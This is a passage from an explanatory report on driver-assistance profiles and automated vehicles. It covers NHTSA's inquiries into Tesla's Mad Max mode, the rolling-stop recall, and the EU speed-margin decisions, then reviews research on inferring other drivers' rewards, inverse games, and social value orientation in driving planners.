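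### The Mad Max inquiry and the wider investigation

On October 24, 2025, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said it was seeking information from Tesla about its Mad Max driver assistance mode. Some drivers had reported on social media that cars using the mode could exceed the speed limit. Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* that NHTSA considered the human behind the wheel fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. Tesla had reposted a social media message recommending the mode to people who were running late. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result, and drivers could still select Mad Max in August 2026.

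The agency had already opened a wider investigation that month, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six cases, a car ran a red light at an intersection and crashed. Some cars appeared to have stopped at the light before driving on. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

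NHTSA holds the driver responsible for supervising FSD, so its investigation focuses on whether the software does unexpected things that the driver has no time to prevent. Running a red light is a malfunction in any profile, but the Mad Max profile is meant to drive faster. Drivers who select it can expect it to speed and can usually slow the car down, so by that reasoning the speeding is their responsibility.

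In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and four media reports. It asked, among other things, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It did not include speeding in its list of violation types, or the profile in use in the 33 items of data it requested for each incident. Tesla's answers may therefore not show whether the aggressive profiles break traffic laws more often than the cautious ones.

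NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for most of the questions to February 23, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand. 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that in early September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall.

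### The rolling-stop recall

In an earlier case, NHTSA's concerns led Tesla to remove a behavior that drivers had chosen. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of FSD testers a function called "rolling stop," which let the car pass a stop sign without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for using it:

- The driver had enabled it in the profile settings.
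- The car was approaching an intersection where every road had a stop sign.
- The car was traveling below 5.6 mph.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The Drive reported that the rolling-stop function came with the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles. Rolling stops appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop, according to Insurance Journal (2022). In Assertive, the vehicle also followed the car ahead more closely and changed lanes more often, CarExpert noted.

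Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall all 53,822 cars with the software. The recall was an over-the-air update that disabled rolling stops. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. This is only weak evidence that the function was safe, because serious crashes are rare and it had been in use for about 15 months, at first in very few cars.

The conditions show that Tesla had tried to confine rolling stops to low-risk situations, and many human drivers also make rolling stops at empty intersections. But two of the conditions depended on what the car detected. If it missed a cyclist, the cyclist would bear most of the risk of a maneuver that saved the people in the car a second or two.

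The recall also shows that a driver's consent is not enough to make a setting acceptable. Drivers had chosen a profile that included rolling stops and were legally responsible for the car, yet Tesla had to treat the function as a safety defect. Tesla issued another recall in 2023, for all 362,758 cars with the FSD beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that the software could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits. NHTSA can therefore act when the software speeds, even though the agency holds drivers responsible.

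### Who gains and who bears the risk

A faster profile saves time only for the people in the car, but it adds risk for them and everyone nearby. The table shows this trade-off for ten miles of clear road with a 65 mph limit. Braking distance increases with the square of speed if the car brakes equally hard.

| Speed | Time for ten miles | Braking distance compared with 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 9.2 minutes | 1.00 |
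| 71.5 mph (10 percent over) | 8.4 minutes | 1.21 |
| 84 mph (as in the video) | 7.1 minutes | 1.67 |

At 84 mph, the passengers save about two minutes, and the car needs two-thirds more distance to brake to a stop. In traffic they would save less time, because the car would often have to slow down for other vehicles.

Passengers have some reasons to be careful, since they could be hurt in a crash and the driver has to pay any speeding fine. But a pedestrian or another driver takes on extra risk without saving any time, and had no say in the profile. A passenger's choice of Mad Max shows how much they value their time and how much risk they accept for themselves, but not how much risk they should be allowed to impose on others. In a reward function, somebody other than the passenger would have to set the weight on risk to others, or replace it with a fixed limit.

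Human drivers already make the same choice whenever they speed, so the menu arguably changes little, but one difference is that a manufacturer designs and sells the behavior and can change it in many cars at once. 力基咨询 reports that FSD had 1.48 million paying users in mid-2026. If an update makes a profile more aggressive, every car using that profile changes, including those whose owners were content with the old version.

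The argument applies much less to cautious profiles. A slow car can hold up traffic or provoke risky overtaking, but a passenger who wants gentle braking and large gaps seldom puts others in danger. Regulators could therefore let people choose a calmer ride and limit only how aggressively the car may drive. An owner-set maximum speed, which Tesla removed, is harmless in this sense as long as it can only slow the car down.

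### Would drivers override a timid car?

Supporters of faster profiles can reply that if a car drives too timidly, people will press the accelerator or switch the system off, and the cautious software will protect nobody. There is some evidence for this. In the Porsche simulator study, drivers often corrected the speed of the system that did not learn from them. IT之家 describes unsuitable speed as a common reason for taking over from FSD. But some of the owners who took over thought the car was too fast, and a more aggressive profile would not help them.

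Drivers can override the software, and federal crash investigators established that one driver did so in a fatal crash, according to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. People override a system for many reasons, so this case is not evidence that timid driving leads to crashes.

The reply also assumes that the software, even in a fast profile, is safer than the driver who would replace it. Tesla advertises FSD as seven times safer than human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and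 has fewer safety features.

They also object that Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver overrides the system ten seconds before the crash, Tesla does not count the crash as involving FSD. Even a fair average for all FSD driving would not show whether Mad Max drives more safely than its users. That would require crash counts and mileage for each profile, on comparable roads.

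### Limits on the menu

European regulators have started to limit how far a car may exceed the speed limit. Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the version of FSD that the Netherlands approved could drive up to 50 percent above the limit it detected. On a 50 km/h street, it could drive at up to 75 km/h.

In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked the European Commission and EU member states to reject two speed functions in Tesla's FSD. It argued that letting drivers set a margin above the speed limit was illegal (ETSC, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). In October, however, Germany's transport ministry announced an agreement with Tesla on a 10 percent margin and offered to support EU-wide approval on those terms. On November 3, the Dutch vehicle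 authority approved Tesla's request to cut the margin from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). EU member states may vote on the system on December 15 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

The new margin lowers the top speed on a 50 km/h street from 75 to 55 km/h. Braking to a stop takes 125 percent more distance from 75 km/h than from 50, and 21 percent more from 55. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that the German ministry allowed a margin because slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow. That reason concerns other road users as well as the passenger. It can justify keeping pace with surrounding traffic, but not speeding on an empty street because someone is late.

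A speed cap also doesn't stop a car that stays within 10 percent of the limit from following closely, changing lanes often and forcing others to brake. Talk2Drive's speed check had the same weakness. Limiting those behaviors would take further rules, such as a minimum time to collision that no profile can lower. The rolling-stop recall went further than a cap by removing rolling stops from every profile.

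Other measures aim to improve drivers' supervision or to produce evidence. Holding drivers responsible works only if they understand that they are supervising. Germany called Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver must stay attentive, and Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving." In the United States it kept the old name but added "Supervised." Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage and traffic violations as well as crashes, which would help detect law-breaking that has not yet hurt anyone.

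A robotaxi may have no driver to hold responsible. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The car lacks conventional pedals and a steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a passenger who chose an aggressive profile could not correct it by braking. In October, NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate. If it does, it can't repeat its answer about Mad Max, that the human behind the wheel is responsible.

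## Inferring what other drivers want

A driving profile determines how a car behaves, but to merge or cross an intersection, the car also has to predict what the drivers around it will do. Software can collect weeks of data on the car's owner but only a few seconds on each nearby driver, which is too little to fit a reward function from scratch.

Most of the learning has to happen before the car encounters a driver. Engineers fit reward functions to other people's recorded driving and keep a few as candidates. On the road, the car only has to work out which candidate best matches that driver.

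### Choosing among candidate drivers

In her thesis, Sadigh used two candidates, an attentive driver and a distracted one. She fitted a general reward function to driving demonstrated in a simulator, then adjusted it by giving the distracted driver a lower weight on avoiding collisions. The car keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action it observes:

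new P(style) ∝ old P(style) × P(action | situation, car's own action, style)

The last term comes from the maximum-entropy model. For example, suppose the car edges forward at an intersection and an approaching driver can brake or carry on. An attentive driver brakes with probability 0.8 and a distracted one with probability 0.2.

If the car starts with even odds and the driver brakes, the two products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 80 and 20 percent. The table continues the example over two more nudges.

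| Driver's response | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Brakes | 80% | 20% |
| Brakes again | 94% | 6% |
| Carries on | 80% | 20% |

The calculation is fast enough to run during a drive, but it can overstate the certainty of its result. A driver who brakes for two seconds has probably made one decision. If the software treats every tenth of a second as independent evidence, it will assign near certainty to its answer after a single response.

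The car also can't identify a style that is missing from its list. A driver who sees the car but refuses to give way will carry on, so the car will classify that driver as distracted. This mistake matters if the driver then speeds up to close the gap, which a distracted driver would be unlikely to do.

### Nudging to find out

Watching a driver doesn't always provide evidence of whether they are attentive. If the car stays well back, attentive and distracted drivers may both carry on with probability 0.95. If the car initially considers the two types equally likely, multiplying each type's probability by 0.95 and rescaling leaves both at 50 percent, however long the car watches.

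Sadigh's solution, active information gathering, rewards the planner for reducing its uncertainty. She measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities, H. With two candidates and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. The planner maximizes

λ × (H before − H after) + r

where r is the car's ordinary reward, for things such as avoiding collisions, and λ (lambda) sets how much the information is worth. The planner has to choose before it sees the response, so it uses the responses that each candidate reward function predicts.

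In the example, staying back leaves the entropy at 1 bit. Edging forward reduces it to 0.72 bits whether or not the driver brakes, a gain of 0.28 bits. If edging forward lowers the ordinary reward by 0.1 units, the planner will do it whenever λ is above 0.36. The gain shrinks as the car's estimate becomes more certain. At 95 percent certainty, edging forward again would gain only 0.06 bits on average, so a planner with a λ of 1 would stay back.

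Sadigh's simulated car found several ways to provoke a response from another driver, although its software had no rule for nudging people. On a highway, it moved partly into the other driver's lane or braked slightly in front of them. At an intersection, it inched forward.

The same method can estimate what a driver intends to do. In another simulation, the car estimated whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane. The car slowed down and moved aside to make room, which encouraged a driver who wanted to merge to start moving over. The driver finished merging sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

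Sadigh also tested the method with eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. They also drove near a passive car, which avoided collisions and updated its estimate from whatever happened. Averaged across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 66 percent for attentive drivers and 34 percent for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both kinds of driver.

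The active car also adapted to what it learned. When drivers were distracted, it returned to its own lane on the highway, braked less in front of them, and stopped or even backed up at the intersection. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that active information gathering improved efficiency as well as the estimates.

These results show that a nudge can distinguish two very different kinds of driver, but real drivers also include people who glance at a phone now and then and people who respond differently when a crash could hurt them. Sadigh also found that the car's ordinary reward did not always keep it safe, and in some cases it came dangerously close to the other vehicle or collided with it. A nudge works by giving someone a reason to react, so the car needs firm limits on what it may do to learn about another driver.

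### Inferring several drivers' rewards at once

Drivers also react to one another. If a driver on a ramp slows down and lets a truck pass, they may like driving slowly, or they may be in a hurry but expect the truck not to brake. Software that ignores the truck could mistake a driver in a hurry for one who likes driving slowly.

An inverse game infers the rewards of all the drivers together. It usually assumes that their trajectories form a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could do better by changing only their own trajectory. The software follows much the same loop as ordinary IRL, but in each round it has to solve all the drivers' planning problems jointly to compute the equilibrium.

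*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a game-theoretic model to recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. It estimates ten parameters for each driver, including a preferred speed, a reaction delay and a weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic.

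Computing time rises quickly with the number of drivers. Computing the trajectories took 0.4 seconds for one vehicle, 1.9 for two, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four. Fitting the numbers takes many such solutions, because the researchers tried 28 sets of numbers per vehicle and went through all the vehicles twice. Four vehicles would need 224 solutions, or nearly 40 minutes at 10.4 seconds each, for an encounter that typically lasted about eight seconds. This is acceptable for building a traffic simulator, the purpose of the study, but too slow for a car to use while merging.

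The game predicted the positions of unfamiliar vehicles somewhat better than simpler models did. Its average error was 7.45 meters, against 7.78 for a version in which each driver planned around fixed predictions of the others, and 8.38 for an IRL model with one reward for everyone. The advantage over fixed predictions was 0.47 meters for vehicles that had another vehicle to interact with and only 0.07 for the rest, so it seems to come from modeling how drivers react to each other. But the game used the average numbers for a group, such as drivers turning left at a signal, for each unfamiliar driver. The test therefore shows only that a game describes typical drivers slightly better, and whether it can identify a particular stranger's reward remains untested here.

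The recordings also contained little information about how strongly drivers avoid conflicts. For 71 percent of the drivers checked, changing the weight on conflicts barely affected how well the model matched the recording, because the cars had seldom come close enough for the weight to matter. Yet when Khakpour and colleagues simulated much tighter encounters, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut collisions from 43 to 12 percent of encounters. They recommend setting this weight from safety targets instead of estimating it from ordinary traffic.

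### Faster answers and mistaken beliefs

A neural network can do most of the computing in advance. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, trained one on simulated encounters for about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer. The trained network could then generate 1,000 plausible goals for another driver in about 7 milliseconds, without solving any games. The car still has to solve a game to plan its own response.

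It outputs a range of goals with probabilities, whereas many earlier inverse games returned only the single goal that best fit the observations. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches at a simulated intersection, where the other driver might go straight or turn left across the automated car's path. The table shows collision rates when the other driver turned left. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner was given the other driver's goal.

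| How the car judged the other driver's goal | Other driver arrived first | Car arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| All likely goals, weighted by probability | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Only the most probable goal | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Only the best-fitting goal | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| A guess based on past drivers | 17.8% | 7.6% |

Choosing the best-fitting goal was hardly better than guessing. Before the other driver starts to turn, going straight and turning left fit the observations equally well, so the method may pick either one and commit the car to it. A car that tracks both goals can wait until the other driver's movements show which one is correct.

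These tests favored the new method because the simulated drivers played the kind of game the planner assumed and had the same mix of goals as the drivers in the training data. The method inferred where a driver was going, which is simpler than inferring a full set of preferences.

Even a good method cannot infer some preferences from observed driving. In a highway simulation, Jain and colleagues placed one car behind another on a single lane and inferred the rear driver's preferred speed. When the front car was slower than the rear driver wanted to go, the observations contained little information about the preferred speed, and the network correctly returned a wide range of speeds.

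Visual cues can help a network infer what another driver intends when the car's movements don't. In another test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so color served as a turn signal. When the network was given the other car's appearance as well as its movements, the collision rate in the most dangerous situation fell from 1.6 percent to zero. Real turn signals are less reliable than these colors, but reading them is safer than nudging the other driver.

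Most inverse games also assume that the drivers already know one another's rewards. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, two drivers block each other because each is wrong about which lane the other wants. An ordinary inverse game would infer that both want to stay where they are. The level-2 method estimates both what each driver wants and what each believes the other wants.

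This requires four estimates instead of two for two drivers, and 16 instead of four for four drivers. The researchers also proved that the problem is non-convex, so a search can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but still wrong. In their lane-change simulation, the method's first estimates attributed the standoff to each driver believing that the other was heading for the middle of the road. The method later corrected one of these estimated beliefs fully, but the other remained inaccurate because it no longer affected how the cars drove once they had separated.

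Real traffic does not always fit the assumptions of a single game. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined 11,879 encounters from six public datasets. Depending on the dataset and the type of encounter, both drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34 to 59 percent of cases, which suits a game with simultaneous moves. One driver clearly changed speed first in 34 to 55 percent, which suits a game with a leader and a follower.

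A driver who changes speed after another driver does is not necessarily reacting. Li and colleagues found a measurable response to the other driver's change in only about 41 percent of the cases they could assess. In the rest, the driver had already begun to change speed. The study measured only speed, so it could have missed drivers who responded by steering. Even so, an inverse game that treats every speed change as part of an interaction may infer preferences from actions that had nothing to do with the other driver.

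### A test against real lane changes

All these methods depend on a model of how people drive, and a model that works in a simulator may fail on real roads. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a copy of the IRL driver model used by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues. The model's reward had four features: speed, staying in the lane, staying on the road and distance from other cars.

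The test used drone recordings of German highways, which contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left. The researchers tried to learn a separate reward from each one. The fitting failed for 2,302, apparently because the algorithm tried to reward drivers for departing from their preferred speed. In the other 3,279, every human driver had changed lanes safely. The researchers put a simulated driver with the learned reward into each of these situations and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

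| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even the successful lane changes were riskier than the human ones. The simulated drivers changed lanes when they were closing on the car ahead much faster, relative to the gap, than human drivers were, and their average time gap was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for humans.

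Many of the collisions came from the distance feature. When a person moves into a gap in the left lane, they get closer to the cars already there. The model can account for this only by treating the person as caring little about being near other cars, so it learns a low weight on avoiding collisions. The simulated driver then gains nothing by changing lanes, so it stays where it is and hits the car ahead. Fitting the weights to real driving therefore made the faulty feature more harmful.

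In the test, each simulated driver planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. At the average speed in the recordings, a car travels about six meters in that time, so the plan could not account for the benefit of overtaking a truck farther up the road. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of steps from the original work and the length of each step from the video. They attribute the failures mainly to the features and left longer planning horizons for later work, so the test does not show how much a longer horizon would help. They also did not connect the model to a car's planner, which might tolerate some of the errors.

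Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing distance with time to collision, learning several reward functions, and allowing for randomness in people's choices. The conflict term in Khakpour and colleagues' more recent game similarly depends on how close two cars will come over the next 1.5 seconds if they keep their current speeds and directions, so a nearby car moving safely alongside counts for less than one on a collision course. Khakpour's team also tested their model on drivers it had not been fitted to, which Siebinga's team did not do.

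Bayes' rule only compares the candidate driver models with one another, so a car that uses it may not detect that they are all this poor. Suppose a driver does something that has a 1 percent chance under the attentive model and a 0.1 percent chance under the distracted one. If the two models started out equally likely, the probability of "attentive" rises to 91 percent, although neither model predicted the action. Software can catch some of these cases by also checking how probable the action was under the best candidate. When that probability is very low, it is safer to treat the driver's type as unknown.

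## Measuring selfishness and cooperation in traffic

The methods in the previous section mostly infer what other drivers want for themselves, such as a higher speed or a left turn. But whether a driver lets someone merge also depends on how much they care about the other person's progress. Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that represents how much weight a person gives to another's reward relative to their own.

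### From sharing money to sharing the road

SVO comes from experiments in which people divide payoffs between themselves and someone else. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces the idea to the psychologists Messick and McClintock in 1968. It describes an early test, the ring measure, in which people make 24 such choices. A newer test, the slider measure, has six main questions with nine possible divisions each. The formula, given in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), uses a person's average choices:

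SVO = arctan((average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50))

Someone who keeps 85 on average and gives the other person 75 has an SVO of arctan(25/35), or about 36 degrees. The test classifies people above about 57 degrees as altruistic, those between about 22 and 57 as cooperative, those between about −12 and 22 as individualistic, and those below −12 as competitive. People's scores help predict how much they cooperate in other experiments and how much they give to charity.

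In driving, the angle φ (phi) combines two rewards:

g = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)

The driver chooses the action with the highest g. Suppose yielding lowers a driver's reward by 2 units and raises the other driver's by 5, while not yielding leaves both at zero.

| Orientation | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | g from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −4.9 |
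| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |

The driver yields if 5 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which means tan φ exceeds 0.4 and φ is above about 22 degrees. A competitive driver at −45 degrees values the other's loss as much as their own gain, and would give up almost 5 units to stop the other driver from gaining 5.

### Predicting 92 merges

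Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built SVO into a planner for automated cars. They first used maximum-entropy IRL to learn drivers' reward functions from the NGSIM highway recordings. The planner then repeats five steps:

1. Observe the positions and movements of the surrounding cars.
2. Estimate each driver's angle. The planner predicts the path a driver would take at each of several candidate angles, and gives more probability to angles whose predictions are closer to the actual path.
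3. Choose an angle for the automated car itself.
4. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each car tries to maximize its own g. This provides both the car's plan and its predictions for the others.
5. Carry out the car's part of the solution.

Schwarting and colleagues found the equilibrium by writing down the mathematical conditions that every car's best plan must satisfy and solving them together. This is faster than letting each car in turn respond to the others' latest plans until none of them changes, which can take too many rounds. However, it guarantees only that no small change to a car's path would be an improvement. The solution must also satisfy fixed safety constraints, whatever the angles.

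The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges from a ramp into congested traffic. The baseline had no interaction, so each driver planned as if the others would keep to their lanes.

| Model | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
| Game in which every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed SVO for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with SVO updated during the merge | 0.753 |

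The paper's headline result is a 25 percent reduction in squared error relative to the non-interactive baseline, or about 13 percent when error is measured as a distance. The game alone accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 25 percent reduction, and SVO for about 19.

The gain shows that drivers differ in ways worth estimating, but it doesn't show that they differ in how much they care about others. SVO adds an extra number that the model can adjust for each driver. A different number that affected how likely a driver was to slow down, such as one for patience or attention, might also have improved the predictions, but the table doesn't include such an alternative.

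### A trait or a reaction to the moment

A driver's SVO can appear to change during a single merge, which suggests that it is not a stable trait. In one example from Schwarting and colleagues, both drivers appeared egoistic two seconds in, and the driver in the through lane left too little room for the other car to merge. By five seconds, that driver had dropped back and appeared more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and appeared egoistic again. The model that allowed such changes also made the best predictions.

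Some of these swings may come from a lack of evidence, because a driver with nobody to yield to drives much the same way at any angle. In a simulation where the researchers set a driver's true angle to 80 degrees, the estimate was poor before the cars interacted, became accurate while they did, and drifted away afterward. But in the recorded merge, the estimate also changed while the two drivers were interacting.

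Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged among (P < 0.002). A driver whose lane is about to end has more to lose by waiting. Personality is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the same person may merge from a ramp on one trip and be in the through lane on the next.

*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the urgency of a trip strongly affects how people drive, so recordings are not a fair way to judge whether they are altruistic or egoistic. Suppose a driver is late for surgery and would lose 6 units by yielding instead of 2. The driver now yields only if tan φ exceeds 1.2, or φ exceeds about 50 degrees. A prosocial driver at 45 degrees would not yield, and a car that assumed the usual loss of 2 would conclude that the driver's angle was below 22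 degrees.

A single angle can also fail to distinguish different kinds of driver. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) contrasts a selfish driver, who cares a lot about themselves and little about others, with a reckless one, who cares little about either. The formula can't represent the reckless driver because the squares of its two weights always add up to one, so both weights can't be small. The paper also notes that drivers usually can't see where others are going or why. They can consider another person's safety and comfort, but not a goal they don't know.

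These problems matter less if the car uses the estimate only to predict the next few seconds, because a driver who is dropping back now will probably continue to do so, whatever the reason. They are more serious if the car treats the estimate as a lasting trait of the driver and predicts that someone who yielded once will yield again.

### Who benefits from avoiding a crash

The formula requires every reward to belong either to the driver or to the other person, but avoiding a crash benefits both. In a merge on Interstate 80 analyzed in *SocialTraj*, a driver going about 16 meters per second was moving into a lane where the nearest car was going 7. The driver braked hard within about a second, and the estimated SVO rose to almost 45 degrees. But an egoistic driver would also brake before moving in beside a much slower car.

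*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing "self" and "other" with individual and group rewards. The individual reward covers progress and staying on the intended path, which depend only on the driver's own actions. The group reward covers keeping the two cars apart, which depends on both drivers. An angle between −90 and 90 degrees again sets the balance between the two rewards. But this changes what the angle measures, because a driver who is only afraid of a crash can get the same score as a considerate one.

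The researchers filmed a Shanghai intersection during rush hour and extracted 613 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car going straight. Estimating the angle reduced the model's average error on short predictions by 9 percent. The angle also changed within a single turn. In one case, an oncoming driver slowed to let a left-turning driver go first. The turning driver accelerated, which the model classified as competitive, then eased off and became cooperative once the gap was safe.

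Competitive driving was not necessarily dangerous. Among drivers who turned before the oncoming car, those classified as competitive averaged −19 degrees and those classified as cooperative averaged 15 degrees. The competitive drivers tended to start with a longer lead (3.5 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds), although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07). The time separating the two cars at the crossing point did not differ significantly between the groups.

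Zhao and colleagues then simulated both styles. With a lead of 2.5 seconds, turning competitively caused a collision. With a lead of 3.5 seconds, it was safe, but the car made hardly any more progress than a cooperative one. The researchers suggest that people turn competitively anyway to show that they won't yield, which helps the other driver to plan. If so, a negative angle can reflect an attempt to signal rather than a wish to make someone else worse off.

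### Lane changes around Waymo cars

In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) studied cooperation in 7,636 lane changes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo in several US cities. They used an algorithm to sort the drivers into two groups by how they moved, without estimating SVO, and labeled one group cooperative. Cooperative lane-changers moved over more slowly and at a shallower angle, and cooperative followers braked more for the car moving in.

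| Role | Automated cars labeled cooperative | Human drivers labeled cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Following the car that moved in | 33.1% | 26.1% |

These labels are open to the same objection as SVO estimates. Cooperative followers ended up about 5 meters per second slower on average, and some of them may have been braking for a red light or a line of cars. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are open to interpretation. Because the dataset contains inaccuracies, they present the study as a method rather than a basis for conclusions about Waymo's traffic.

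Chung and colleagues also tested how often lane changes are social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, both drivers do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each could gain by exploiting the other's cooperation or fears being exploited. The researchers found such dilemmas in only about 4 percent of cases from the lane-changer's point of view and 11 percent from the follower's, whereas Schwarting and colleagues describe driving as a series of them. The percentages are uncertain because Chung and colleagues inferred the drivers' payoffs from their behavior, using a model that predicted individual outcomes only moderately well.

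Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, so the data can't show whether a driver who cooperates once tends to do so again. To test whether SVO is a trait, researchers would have to follow the same drivers through many encounters, in different roles and with different degrees of urgency.

### Choosing the automated car's own angle

An automated car that uses SVO also needs its own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set it, or the car could adjust it to the situation, for example by becoming more competitive during a merge. Letting the user set it raises the same problem as Tesla's Mad Max profile, because a passenger would decide how much everyone else's time and comfort count.

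Researchers have also searched for the best angle in simulation. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente et al., 2021) used reinforcement learning to train four automated cars that shared a highway with 20 simulated human drivers while another vehicle tried to merge. It tested angles from 0 to 90 degrees and scored each by how often merges failed and how often vehicles crashed. The best angle was between the two extremes. An egoistic car has no reason to make room. A fully altruistic car gives no weight to its own progress, so two of them meeting at an intersection could each wait for the other to go.

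The results also depended on whose rewards the cars took into account. When they gave weight to one another's rewards but not to those of human drivers, a human driver trying to merge failed in most runs. When they gave weight to both, only 12.2 percent of merges failed. But when just one of the four cars was altruistic, the failure rate was 74.4 percent. By design, no car in the scene could make room alone, so this result doesn't show that a single altruistic car is useless on ordinary roads.

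The best angle also depends on how other people drive. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) found that altruistic cars trained among cautious simulated drivers did badly among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on others to yield. Training among moderate or mixed drivers worked better. The researchers consider it almost impossible to infer a stranger's preferences during a short encounter, so they trained cars to cope with many kinds of driver instead.

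Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, trained simulated cars to drive past a pedestrian who wanted to cross, using five social value orientation angles from 0 to 80 degrees. In one example, the car at 0 degrees accelerated to stop the pedestrian from crossing first, while the car at 80 degrees slowed down early to let them cross. None of the cars hit the pedestrian in testing, even when the pedestrian ignored the car.

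A weakness of this design is that the more considerate a car is meant to be, the less it is penalized for hitting someone. The collision penalty of 100 is part of the car's own reward, so the formula multiplies it by cos φ. The penalty falls to about 17 at 80 degrees and would disappear at 90. Schwarting and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping collision avoidance as a fixed constraint, so the angle affects only matters such as delay and comfort.

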